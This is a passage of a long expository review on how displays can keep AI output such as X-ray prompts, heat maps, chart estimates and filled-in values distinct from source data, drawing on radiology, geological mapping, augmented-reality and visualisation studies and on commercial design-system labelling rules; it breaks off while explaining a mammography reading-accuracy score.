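# Keeping AI output visually distinct from the data it interprets

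## Why it matters whether viewers can tell AI output from data

Many displays now combine measured data with a machine's interpretation of it. A common example is a chest X-ray, where a scanner records how much radiation passed through each part of the chest and a program then draws a box around a patch of lung that might be a tumour. The X-ray image is the source data, meaning whatever an instrument measured or recorded before any model interpreted it. The box is AI output, meaning anything a model adds: a mark, a label, a score, an estimate, or a value filled in where no measurement exists. AI output drawn on top of the source data is called an overlay.

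The radiologist who reads this image has to decide whether the patient needs more tests, and the box is only advice. To weigh it, she must know which marks on the screen came from the program, since hospital staff also put letters and measurements on X-rays, and she must be able to see the tissue under and around the box. She also needs some idea of what she would have concluded from the bare image, because otherwise her agreement adds nothing to the program's opinion. A viewer can easily lose that idea even when the box is bright yellow and clearly not anatomy.

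Radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that points out possible abnormalities in medical images, for about 30 years, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The mark that CAD places at a suspicious location is called a prompt. In older systems, engineers specified the shapes, sizes and textures that would trigger a prompt. Newer systems use deep learning to work out the relevant features from large sets of example images, so engineers cannot look up why a prompt appeared. Developers have tried to explain prompts with heat maps, colour layers that show how strongly each part of an image relates to the model's output. A heat map covers far more of the image than a box marking a suspicious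 location does.

### Four design choices

Anyone who adds AI output to a display has to settle four matters, whether or not they think about them.

- **Provenance cue.** This is a visible sign, such as a colour, line style or label, that tells the viewer a machine produced an element.
- **Placement.** The output can lie on the data, stand beside it, or sit in a separate window or report.
- **Occlusion.** This is the hiding or weakening of source data by something drawn over it. It depends on placement, but also on whether the designer draws a thin outline or a filled patch.
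- **Timing.** In a concurrent display the output is visible from the moment the person first sees the data. In a second-reader display it appears only after the person has examined the data unaided. In an on-demand display it stays hidden until the person asks for it.

Meeting one of these aims does not make up for missing another. A clearly labelled heat map can still hide a faint shadow, and a prompt that hides nothing can still lead the radiologist to make up her mind before she has looked. Some of the aims are also in tension. *Can AI Mitigate Human Perceptual Biases?* (Geuy, Rising and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study on line charts, recommended both placing AI output close to the data and not blocking the data.

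A label that tells people where a statement came from can also change how much they believe it. Brady and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors, including radiologists, received identical information about a chest X-ray and judged it less reliable when it appeared to come from an AI system rather than a human expert. Labeling AI output may therefore make people trust it less even when it is right, though this is not a reason to hide the source.

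### Inferred lines on geological maps

Geologists had to separate observation from inference on the same map long before computers interpreted data. A geologist can trace a fault where rock is exposed, but must infer its course where soil or water covers it. *Field Description of the Scientific and Locational Accuracy of Geologic Features* (Soller, Lindquist and Matti, 2002) dates the American convention to 1888, when John Wesley Powell, director of the US Geological Survey, ruled that mapmakers should draw faults as full lines where someone had traced them and as broken lines elsewhere. In a 1956 memorandum, the survey's chief geologist, W. H. Bradley, refined this to solid lines for accurate locations, long dashes for approximate ones, short dashes for indefinite or inferred ones, and dots for concealed features. Mapmakers also used queried lines, marked with question marks. Bradley added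 that many dashed lines did not make a map worse, as long as readers could judge the accuracy of what they saw.

When Soller and colleagues looked through map legends from the previous 30 years, they found that even the code's plain solid line had widely varying meanings from one map to the next. It also wasn't always clear whether a dash meant that the geologist was unsure the feature was a fault at all, or sure it was a fault but unsure where it ran. The draft standard they described therefore recorded the two separately, as scientific confidence (what the feature is and whether it exists) and locational accuracy (whether the geologist could observe it, and how precisely it is placed on the map). The Federal Geographic Data Committee endorsed the finished standard for the whole country in August 2006, according to USGS's *FGDC Digital Cartographic Standard for Geologic Map Symbolization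 (PostScript Implementation)* (2006).

A dashed box on an X-ray is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that a machine drew the box, that its identification of the patch as a tumour is uncertain, or that the tumour's edges are only approximate. To convey all three, a designer needs more than one visual sign and a legend that stays the same across products.

The comparison is limited, though, because the reader of a geological map sees only a geologist's interpretation and cannot check a dashed fault against the rock. The radiologist can check the overlay against the source data, provided that the overlay leaves the data visible.

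### What an overlay does to the data beneath it

Graphics software usually draws a translucent layer by taking a weighted average at each pixel:

shown value = a × overlay + (1 − a) × data

A flat overlay with opacity *a*, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid), multiplies differences in the data beneath it by (1 − *a*), whatever its own shade. For example, on a greyscale X-ray where 0 is black and 255 is white, two neighbouring spots with values of 120 and 130 might mark the edge of a faint nodule. A flat patch with a value of 200 at 40% opacity changes the darker spot to 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 120 = 152 and the lighter one to 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 130 = 158. Both spots become brighter, but the difference between them shrinks from 10 to 6.

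Heat maps are rarely flat, and an uneven overlay adds structure of its own:

shown difference = a × difference in overlay + (1 − a) × difference in data

Suppose the heat map fades from 200 over the darker spot to 185 over the lighter one. The fade contributes 0.4 × (−15) = −6, which cancels the 6 levels of difference that remained, and the edge of the nodule disappears. If the heat map fades to 180 instead, the shown values are 152 and 150, so the spot that is lighter in the X-ray appears darker. A gradient in the heat map can also create an edge where the X-ray is uniform.

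The viewer cannot undo this blending by eye. A shown value of 152 could come from data of 120 under an overlay of 200, or from data of 140 under an overlay of 170. Colour helps a little, because software applies the formula separately to red, green and blue, so a tint over a grey image at least shows that something lies on top. But the overlay still shrinks the differences in brightness that carry the information in an X-ray. The dependable remedy is a control that sets *a* to zero, so that the viewer can compare the bare image with the blended one.

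A box outline has an opacity of 1 along a line a few pixels wide and 0 everywhere else, so it hides the image under the line and leaves the rest visible. For most purposes this is much better than shading the whole region, but not if the line runs along the margin that the radiologist wants to inspect.

### Close to the data or clear of it

Moving AI output off the image avoids occlusion, but the viewer must then remember a location or description while looking from one to the other. In *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, Wickens and Carswell (1995) argued that displays used for the same task or mental operation should appear close together. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022) explain the converse in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*. Elements that a person does not need to combine need not be close, and a task that requires focused attention on one of them may go better if they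 are apart.

A radiologist does both kinds of task on one image. An overlay helps with matching the program's box to a shadow, because the radiologist has to combine the two. A clear view is better for judging whether the shadow is a tumour, or for searching the rest of the lungs for something the program missed, because these tasks require attention to the image alone. The principle explains this conflict, but experiments are needed to determine how much each side matters.

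In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), sixteen people, half of them army personnel, searched hilly terrain displayed on the walls of a room. They wore glasses that simulated a see-through helmet display. They looked for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, each of which was the only target in 30% of trials. In the remaining 10%, a nuclear device appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The experimenters gave the device higher contrast than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took precedence.

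An arrow on the display pointed to every tank and half of the mines, and turned into a sighting mark once the target came into view. The cue was never wrong, and it never pointed to a soldier or to the nuclear device.

Cues made the search for mines much faster, and participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They had orders to put the nuclear device above every other object, but they found it in only 72% of the trials in which it stood near an uncued soldier and 53% of those in which it stood near a cued tank. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the cue had drawn attention to the expected target and away from everything else. Another possible explanation is that participants reported only one object per trial, so when the arrow led them quickly to a tank, they had less time to come across the device. Tanks and soldiers also differ in appearance. On either reading, correct advice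 about one object made people miss another, and this could happen without a mark covering the missed object.

Moving the sighting mark off the target did not help either. Half of the participants saw the mark over the tank itself, and the other half saw it at a fixed spot on the display, where it signalled only that a tank was somewhere in view. The cued tank drew people away from the device in both groups. But the group with the mark on the target was less accurate at telling friend from foe, which depended on the direction the target faced. Yeh and colleagues had warned that a mark on a target could obscure such details, but they did not conclude that this caused the difference.

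Other research compares overlaid with separated information directly:

- Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled the studies they could find on head-up displays, which project flight information onto the pilot's forward view. Pilots did better with them than with the same information lower down in most tasks. They were worse at noticing events during the final approach to landing, and only when the event was entirely unexpected.
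- Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, showed 54 students a map either over or beside a landscape photograph. Accuracy was similar overall, but the overlay hindered questions that required attention to the landscape.
- *Effects of Color Commonality of Overlay Clutter and Information Access Effort* reports that overlaid map layers helped people answer questions about both layers and cost them accuracy on questions about one. Moving the layers further apart did no measurable harm.

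The pattern is consistent enough to expect that overlays will help viewers check what the AI has pointed out and make it harder for them to find what it has not. However, none of the people in these studies were reading X-rays, and much of the information overlaid on the scene was not inferred by a machine.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

The cues in the 1998 experiment were always right, unlike real AI output. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) describes a similar search task in which sixteen military personnel received cues that were either 100% or 75% reliable. With the less reliable cues, people missed fewer unexpected targets but also benefited less from the cues. They relied less on the cues in general, rather than rejecting only the wrong ones.

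Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of examining the evidence oneself. Brady and colleagues also call this over-reliance. It is useful to separate the two terms because a tendency is hard to observe, but an experimenter can count decisions. Over-reliance is then the share of wrong AI outputs that people accept, and under-reliance is the share of correct AI outputs that they reject.

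Imagine 100 X-rays with a yes-or-no question about each. The AI is right in 80 and wrong in 20. With two possible answers, a viewer who rejects a wrong output gives the right answer. Two displays of the same output might lead to these results:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| All outputs accepted (of 100) | 86 | 74 |
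| Correct decisions (of 100) | 86 | 86 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 12.5% |

With display A, viewers make the 86 correct decisions by accepting 76 right outputs and rejecting 10 wrong ones. With display B, they accept 70 right outputs and reject 16 wrong ones, which also makes 86. A trial that reported only accuracy would therefore not show that viewers accept half of the AI's wrong outputs with display A but only a fifth with display B.

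The tie also depends on how good the AI is. If it is right in a share *p* of cases, then

accuracy = p × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − over-reliance)

At p = 0.8, one percentage point of under-reliance lowers accuracy as much as four points of over-reliance, because right outputs are four times as common as wrong ones. If a hospital installs the program and the AI is right in only 60% of its cases, viewers with the same habits would make 77 correct decisions in 100 with display A and about 85 with display B. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, they would make about 93 with display A and 87 with display B. The worse case is plausible, because Brady and colleagues warn that error rates in use may differ substantially from those in testing when the scanners or the patients differ.

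Something close to this example happened in a laboratory experiment. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 participants study a picture of a small block model and then look for that model among 48 in a room, while wearing a headset that overlays graphics on the real world. One cue was an arrow pointing to the supposed target. Another was a picture of the target that stayed in view, so participants still had to search and compare. For half of the participants, the cues were wrong in about one trial in six: the arrow pointed to a lookalike, or the picture showed a model that was not in the room. The experimenters had warned this group that the cues might fail, and participants could answer that the target was absent.

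People answered correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%. Weighted by how often the cues failed, overall accuracy was roughly 76% with the arrow and 74% with the picture, compared with 65% with no cue. People were also much faster with the arrow, but far less accurate when the machine erred. The few who overruled a wrong arrow took about 41 seconds on average, compared with 11 for those who did not, which suggests that checking was possible and that most people skipped it.

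These rates also need to be compared with how often people err without a cue, because a viewer who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. Participants without a cue chose wrongly about a third of the time, so Warden and colleagues attributed only about half of the errors made with a wrong picture to automation bias, but most of those made with a wrong arrow. Similarly, if the radiologist accepts 86 outputs in 100, the program may be good or she may not be looking at the images. Even if she is right in 80, she may have copied an AI that is right in 80 rather than read every image carefully. Since neither acceptance nor accuracy alone shows independent judgement, an experiment has to include wrong outputs, count them separately from right ones, and establish what people decide without AI output.

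## Line charts that include a machine's estimate

Charts are useful for studying how people use a machine's estimate because an experimenter who makes up the data knows the right answer exactly, which is rarely true of an X-ray. The estimate can be as simple as one line. In the pilot study by Geuy and colleagues, volunteers judged the average height of a jagged line through 12 points. People tend to place this average too low (the "pull-down" effect), and the researchers wanted to know whether an AI estimate would correct this error.

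The researchers trained an image-recognition network on 10,000 such charts. On new charts 100 pixels high, its estimates were off by about 0.3 pixels on average and, unlike people's estimates, did not tend to be too low. They then shifted each estimate at random by up to 3% of the chart's range, partly to discourage over-reliance and partly to see how far off the estimate could be before people stopped trusting it.

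Six volunteers each estimated the average of 50 charts. Each chart appeared for 0.5 to 1.6 seconds, a mask covered it for half a second, and an empty chart then replaced it. The volunteer placed a horizontal line on the empty chart at the remembered average. The first 15 charts came without an AI estimate. For the other 35, the empty chart stayed blank for up to five seconds, then showed the AI estimate as a red line for 0.5 to 1.6 seconds. The red line disappeared before the volunteer answered.

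| | Without the red line | With the red line |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 3.05 s | 2.38 s |
| Mean error (minus means too low) | −6.14 | −5.96 |
| Share of answers that were too low | 85.56% | 83.33% |

Only the difference in time was statistically significant, and it may have little to do with the AI. The unaided charts always came first, so the volunteers had more practice by the time the red line appeared. They probably also had longer to think, because the clock must have started after the blank interval and the red line. An average of 2.38 seconds is too short to include both.

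The errors are more surprising, because the volunteers gained almost nothing from a line that was nearly right. If they had copied it exactly, only about half of their answers would have been too low, since neither the model nor the random shift favoured one direction. Instead, 175 of the 210 aided answers were too low. The volunteers may have ignored the line or remembered it as lower than it was. One reported trying to match it closely, and another reported ignoring it. Six people are too few to show which explanation is right or to rule out a modest benefit.

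We can also learn little from the pilot about keeping AI output distinct from source data. The red line appeared after the chart had gone, so it could not hide the data, and the volunteers could not check the line against the chart. Nobody told them that a machine had drawn it. Because the line was never far wrong, the results don't measure over-reliance. Geuy and colleagues proposed keeping the chart on the screen in future experiments and increasing the random shift until people confidently rejected the estimate.

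### Four aims for showing AI output

After the experiment, Geuy and colleagues set out four aims for anyone who adds AI output to a chart:

1. Give the output a distinct cue, so that people can choose whether to use it. The researchers wrote that they should have told the volunteers what the red line was.
2. Put it on or near the data that people need for the task, because they are already looking there.
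3. Do not block the data. The output could go in the background, for example, whereas lines and heat maps might cover what people need to see.
4. Make overall features of the chart visible at a glance, without altering people's impression of the data as a whole except to make it more accurate.

The experiment did not test any of these aims. It compared one red line with no line, so it could not show whether a different colour, position or degree of transparency would have worked better. Testing the first aim would have required telling some volunteers about the AI and not others, and testing the second and third would have required showing the estimate and the data together. Other research on overlays gives some support to the second and third aims, but the pilot's results do not.

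Closeness conflicts with a clear view, and the fourth aim is also hard to reconcile with the first. People can be influenced by something they take in at a glance before they have decided whether to use it. The exception for changes that improve accuracy also assumes that the AI is right, which the designer cannot know for each chart. Geuy and colleagues suggested making AI output more prominent in tasks where it is usually accurate. That would probably help on average, but it would also make errors most prominent where people have little reason to expect them.

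### When the estimate replaces a missing measurement

The red line was at least an extra element, but when software fills a gap in the data, which statisticians call imputation, the estimate takes the place of a measurement and often looks just like one. In *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) noted that some visualisation systems give little or no sign that they have filled a gap, and tested what happens when a chart marks the estimates.

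The 303 online participants saw line graphs or bar charts of the number of tweets per minute over an hour. The experimenters removed up to 30% of the 60 values at random and filled each gap with a zero, the average of the remaining values, or a point on the straight line between its neighbours. These are simple rules rather than AI, but they leave the viewer with the same problem of reading a chart that mixes real and estimated values. Participants knew that some values were guesses. Some groups judged which half-hour had the higher average, and others judged which had the greater rate of change. Participants also rated their confidence and the quality of the data on scales from 1 to 7.

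The charts treated filled-in values in four ways. They highlighted them with a bright colour, downplayed them with weaker marks such as hollow points or dashed outlines, annotated them with error bars, or removed them and left a gap. The clearest results came from people judging averages in bar charts:

| Filled-in values shown as | Perceived data quality | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured bars | 4.71 | 83% |
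| Bars with error bars | 4.82 | 81% |
| Bars with a faded edge | 4.71 | 80% |
| Sketchy bars | 4.41 | 79% |
| Nothing (value removed) | 3.60 | 76% |
| Points with error bars | 4.26 | 76% |
| Dashed outlines | 4.32 | 75% |

Coloured bars clearly showed which values were estimates, and people read those charts well. This supports a distinct cue better than anything in the red-line pilot. Dashed outlines, which resemble the geologists' sign for an inferred fault, did poorly. Song and Szafir suspected, but did not test, that weak marks break up the chart, so that people group the solid bars together and give the others too little weight. But dashed outlines also did worse than coloured bars when the researchers scored answers against the surviving data alone, so they did not help people set the estimates aside either.

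In the other three combinations of chart and task, the drawing style had no significant effect on accuracy. It still changed what people thought of the data. When participants judged averages in line graphs, perceived quality ranged from 3.60 with gaps to 4.53 with error bars on an unbroken line, and confidence rose from 4.29 to 4.63. Error bars on points that the line skipped scored 3.85 for quality, although they showed the same information.

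People rated data containing bad estimates more highly when the chart showed error bars on an unbroken line. Zero is a poor guess for a missing tweet count, and people judging averages in line graphs gave zero-filled data an average quality rating of 3.77. With these error bars the rating rose to 4.09, while accuracy stayed at around 70%. The bars showed the spread of the values that weren't missing, not the likely error in each estimate. Song and Szafir warned that this design might keep perceived quality high as actual quality fell, but they wanted further tests.

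The choice of estimate often mattered more than its appearance. In the same task, people answered correctly 81% of the time when a straight line between neighbouring values filled the gaps and 71% of the time when zeros did. However, people did slightly better with zeros when judging rates of change in bar charts, which surprised Song and Szafir. The researchers scored answers against the chart with its filled-in values and against the surviving values, but not against the complete data they had started with. Their accuracy figures therefore show how well people read the chart, but not whether the estimates gave people an accurate picture of the complete data.

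### Showing how uncertain a filled-in value is

A colour can show that a value is an estimate without showing how good the estimate is. In *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (2021), Song, Fu and colleagues asked 18 people to choose stocks using scatterplots with some values missing. For half of them, the software left out any stock that lacked a value and stated how many were missing. For the others, it estimated the missing value from the three most similar stocks and added an error bar.

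People who saw the estimates kept more closely to their original plans and reported more confidence. Those who did not struggled to compare stocks and often had to start again. Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly. Five of the 18 participants wanted to see details of the missing values only on request.

People's confidence in the estimates may not have been justified. They accepted an estimate when it followed the trend in the chart, but the software had calculated it by averaging similar stocks, so it would tend to follow the trend whether or not it was right. Song and colleagues did not report whether the estimates led people to choose better stocks.

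Sarma, Guo and colleagues (2022) pointed to a weakness in this earlier work in *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data*. If values go missing purely at random, the remaining ones are still a fair sample, and a viewer loses little by ignoring the gaps. In practice, one group is often more likely to have missing values than another. The researchers therefore made scatterplots of 50 points in two groups and removed 30% or 50% of the observations in a way that depended on the group.

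Each of the 202 participants saw one of six displays. One left out the incomplete points, and another showed estimates as hollow circles. The other four also showed uncertainty, using 95% intervals, probability curves, shading that faded as probability fell, or an animation of possible values.

People's estimates of an average were most biased when the incomplete points were absent. All five displays with estimates probably reduced this bias, and the 95% intervals came closest to removing it. But the four displays that showed uncertainty probably also made people's answers more scattered. Hollow circles reduced the bias without increasing the scatter. When people judged a trend, the benefits were small and inconsistent.

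When estimating averages, people were most confident with the display that misled them most, the one that left out the incomplete points. *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025), a later paper that used the same experiment, reports that the chance of a confidence rating of at least 3 out of 5 was 64% with that display, 52% with hollow circles, and lower still when the display showed uncertainty.

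This seems to contradict Song and Szafir, who found that removing values lowered confidence. A likely reason is that readers can easily see a gap in a series of bars but not a missing point in a scatterplot. Participants in the scatterplot experiment read how many values were missing, but that evidently did not make them cautious enough. Song and Szafir also showed each person every design, which encourages comparison, while Sarma and colleagues showed each person only one.

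Software that fills in missing values often has no measure of uncertainty to display. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that most earlier work on imputation produced single values, which can make people overconfident in the completed data. Newer tools fill gaps with language models. *ChartifyText* (2024) describes one that turns written text into charts, highlights areas where data are missing, and marks inferred values as uncertain. None of the experiments on filled-in values counted separately how often people accepted good estimates and how often they accepted bad ones, so they did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance.

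### What business software prescribes

Commercial analysis software adds AI output to charts in two forms. One is a comment on the data, such as a note explaining a sudden rise. *A Survey on Annotations in Information Visualization* (Rahman, Doppalapudi and colleagues, 2024) defines an annotation as a supplementary shape, text or colour that draws attention to part of the data. That definition includes such comments but excludes marks that represent data directly, such as bars. The other form is a forecast or filled-in value, which looks like one of those marks and is easier to mistake for a measurement.

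In their master's thesis *AIm2*, written with an analytics company, Aldrin and Bånnsgård (2020) designed a dashboard that could add a forecast to a chart of stock levels. A label on the chart showed which AI suggestions were available and which the software had already applied. Some designs also had a switch that would turn off applied suggestions and return the viewer to the source data.

Larger companies publish design systems, which are collections of rules and ready-made parts for their products' interfaces. In SAP's *Analytics*, AI comments appear as dots or lollipop-shaped markers on data points, and clicking one opens a short explanation. Data points can also be drawn as dots, so the marker needs a distinctive colour or shape. SAP's example explanation attributes sales 42% above target to a particular campaign. A viewer could check the percentage on a chart of sales against targets,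 but couldn't tell from the chart whether the campaign was the cause.

IBM's Carbon Design System has more detailed rules for showing how much of a display comes from AI. Its *AI label*, updated in November 2026, places a small "AI" button at the top right of a table if AI generated all of it, in the heading if AI generated a column, at the left end if it generated a row, or beside the text if it generated a single cell. Clicking the button opens an explanation. *Carbon for AI* adds a glow and colour gradient that designers may use only to mark AI content. It limits the glow's spread to keep the text readable.

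These rules would let someone reading a table tell an estimated cell from the measured cells around it, but the label page has no equivalent rule for a single point in a chart. When a user overrides an AI suggestion, Carbon Design System also removes the label and glow and shows a button that restores the suggestion. If an analyst changed an AI estimate from 104 to 105, only that button would show that the value had started as an AI estimate.

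Amazon Web Services takes a narrower approach. Cloudscape Design System's *Generative AI output label* (2024) calls for the words "Generated by AI" and a sparkle icon close to the output. If AI generated a whole list, one label near the heading is enough. Designers must not use the label for anything other than generative AI. That excludes many chart estimates, such as a sales forecast from an ordinary statistical or machine-learning model. An AI-written summary of the forecast would carry the label, but the forecast would not.

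By contrast, *Transparency notices*, from Red Hat's PatternFly design system, tells designers not to label AI-generated images individually, because the labels would distract people and could suggest that whole images or pages had no human input. This advice concerns illustrations on websites. On a chart, a single notice for the whole page would not show viewers which points to doubt.

The companies want labels to influence how much people trust AI output, as well as to separate it from data. Cloudscape Design System's *Visual affordance* (2023) explains that AI can be inaccurate and a distinct appearance helps people form reasonable expectations. It also lists trust, familiarity and greater confidence in using AI among the benefits. A label that raised confidence in every output would increase over-reliance. The Cloudscape, Carbon and SAP pages give no test results on whether their designs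 help people notice a wrong estimate, although IBM reports checking colour contrast.

### How an AI label changes acceptance

Most experiments on AI labels change only what people believe about the content's source. People usually rate the content lower when they believe it came from AI. In studies summarised by *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and meaningful when they believed AI had made them. Readers also preferred news articles presented as human-written, even when the computer-written ones had scored higher for credibility without a label.

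Experts on charts and scientific images react similarly. In a 2026 survey, *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues asked 95 researchers, practitioners and scientists to rate the acceptability of 15 ways of altering a scientific image, including filling gaps in the data. Participants rated each change first as the work of a human designer and later as the work of an AI, and they rated the AI version less acceptable in all 15 cases. The difference was smallest for changes that people disliked from anyone, such as altering the shape of the data. Because everyone rated the human versions first, participants could see that only the source had changed, which may have encouraged them to answer differently. They also rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 3.44 out of 4, even though they were more critical of changes attributed to AI.

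The size of the trust penalty for an AI label depends on the comparison. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge faulty arguments, average trust was 3.69 with a human source label, 2.93 with an AI label and 2.83 with no source label. Compared with no label, the human label raised trust and the AI label did not lower it. Ordinary charts rarely say that a human made each point, so the comparison with no label is probably more relevant to dashboards.

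Other results suggest that AI labels don't always reduce trust. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports that people trusted text written by AI more than text from health professionals, regardless of the label, yet trusted human labels more than AI labels. The earlier studies reviewed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) had mixed results. One found that labels reduced trust even in true headlines, while another found no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility.

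When only some items carry a warning that they are disputed, people find the others more credible, even after the labelling policy is explained to them, according to the research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). If AI labels work the same way, a dashboard that labels its generated summaries but not its forecasts could make the forecasts look more like measurements. Nobody appears to have tested this on a dashboard.

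According to the same paper, a source label gives a category but no evidence about the item itself. The word "AI" beside an estimate doesn't show whether that estimate is right. With display A in the earlier example, viewers accepted 76 right outputs and 10 wrong ones. If a label made them reject a tenth of each group, they would reject one more wrong output but 7.6 more right ones, and their correct decisions would fall from 86 in 100 to about 79. To improve decisions, the label would have to prompt people to check the data, not just trust the AI less.

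*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment that did separate true content from false, using claims illustrated with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the generated images made people less likely to believe the false claims they illustrated. But people used the label as a shortcut for deciding what was true, so they also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. None of these experiments labelled estimates in a chart, mixed right estimates with wrong ones and let people check them against the data, so it is unknown whether an AI label in a dashboard leads to more checking or only to more doubt.

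## Mammograms: prompts shown to everyone or only on request

Mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) are better than charts for testing whether people check AI output against the data, because a biopsy or years of follow-up can show whether a woman had cancer. Researchers can then count how often people reading the images accept right and wrong output. In a screening programme, radiologists and other trained readers examine images from thousands of women without symptoms, fewer than 1% of whom have cancer. They look mainly for masses (dense areas of tissue) and calcifications (tiny calcium deposits that appear bright). If something looks suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests.

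### Early prompts on a separate screen

Regulators approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Its use with digital screening mammograms in the United States rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to the scoping review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

The early systems kept their prompts well away from the source data. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, describe how readers at two British screening centres used one of them, the ImageChecker:

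1. The reader examined the original films and noted any abnormalities.
2. The reader called up the prompts, which appeared on a flat-panel screen over a reduced-resolution copy of the mammogram. An asterisk marked a possible mass, a solid triangle marked possible calcifications, and a four-pointed star marked both together.
3. The reader went back over the mammograms to check the marked areas, added any new findings and decided whether to recall the woman.

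Symbols on the copy could not hide tissue on the film, and readers would not mistake an asterisk for anatomy. The reader had to match each location on the screen to the film, but she had already formed her own opinion by then. The US Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they saw the CAD marks, according to the 2009 review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

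The main problem with the prompts was that so many were false. At the settings Gilbert and colleagues chose, the software produced about 1.5 false mass prompts and one false calcification prompt per woman. Screening 1,000 women at that rate would produce about 2,500 false prompts, and fewer than ten of the women would have cancer. Radiologists learned to dismiss nearly all the prompts. In one study that *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites, they rejected 97.4% of the marks.

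The prompts still changed some decisions. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, from 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 cases. In 31 of these, doctors had diagnosed cancer after readers passed a screening mammogram as normal. With prompts, the radiologists identified these cancers in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they recalled women without cancer in 24% of readings instead of 17%.

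### Larger prompts and more recalls

One way to help readers tell true prompts from false ones is to show the software's score for how likely each area is to be malignant. The version of ImageChecker that Gilbert and colleagues used drew larger symbols for higher scores. Eight readers used it on mammograms from 1996, and the researchers compared prompt size with the final decisions for 315 women who had cancer then or later and 861 who did not.

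| Women recalled | Small prompt | Large prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer, prompt for a mass | 14 of 275 (5%) | 19 of 197 (10%) |
| No cancer, prompt for calcifications only | 2 of 72 (3%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Cancer, prompt for a mass | 17 of 24 (71%) | 49 of 52 (94%) |
| Cancer, prompt for calcifications only | 11 of 14 (79%) | 13 of 19 (68%) |

The rows for cancer include only prompts that lay on the cancer itself. Larger prompts were associated with significantly more recalls in every group except women with cancer whose only prompts were for calcifications. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that readers may recall women with calcifications whatever the size of the prompt, because harmless and malignant calcifications are hard to tell apart. That group had only 33 cases, so the exception could also be due to chance.

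The software drew a large symbol where the image contained strong signs of an abnormality. Readers could see the same signs on the film, so they might have recalled the same women if every prompt had been the same size. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the readers were persuaded by the size of the symbols or by the signs themselves. They found almost no correlation between the size of a prompt and the size of the tumour, and took this as a hint that the prompts had some influence of their own. This is weak evidence, because a small tumour with a ragged edge can look more alarming than a large smooth one. A proper test would have readers judge the same mammograms with prompts of one size and with prompts of varying sizes. The researchers recommended a randomised trial.

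Readers did not follow the prompts blindly. Among women without cancer, they recalled 7% of those whose mammograms had a prompt and 2% of those whose mammograms had none. Over-reliance therefore affected at most 7% of the prompted cases without cancer.

A missing prompt is also AI output, because a reader may take it to mean that there is nothing to find. In 193 of the cancer cases no prompt marked the cancer, and the readers recalled only 29 of these women. The other 164 cases do not all count as over-reliance, because many of the cancers were found years later and may not have been visible in 1996.

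### Asking about one place at a time

Readers can miss a cancer because they never notice it, or because they notice it and decide it is harmless. Conventional prompts were meant to prevent the first kind of mistake. In the on-demand alternative, the program helps with the second:

1. The reader searches the mammogram with no marks on it.
2. When an area looks doubtful, she clicks on it.
3. If the program has a finding at that location, it shows the finding with a score for how likely it is to be malignant.
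4. If the program has no finding there, it shows nothing, and its findings elsewhere stay hidden.

Showing prompts only on request hides most false prompts, because the reader sees only those in places she already suspects. She also sees the score while she is assessing a particular area.

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) tested such a workstation with four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists. The nine readers reviewed 120 cases, including 40 with a malignant mass that the original screening had missed. At false-alarm rates below 10%, they found on average 25.1% of the cancers without CAD and 34.8% with it. Reading took about 85 seconds per case either way.

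That experiment compared on-demand CAD with no CAD. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) added conventional prompts to the comparison. Nine screening radiologists and three trainees read 200 studies twice, once with on-demand CAD and once with prompts. In the session with prompts, the readers recorded their findings before the prompts appeared and again afterwards.

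The accuracy measure takes some explaining. A reader who becomes more willing to report suspicious areas finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. A curve can show this by plotting the share of cancers that she marks in the right place against the share of false alarms. Hupse and colleagues used only the part of the curve where the false-alarm share is between 0 and 0.2, as is typical for screening. A perfect reader would have an area of 0.2 under that part, so the published scores, which are larger, must be rescaled:

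score = area under the curve from 0 to 0.2 ÷ 0.2

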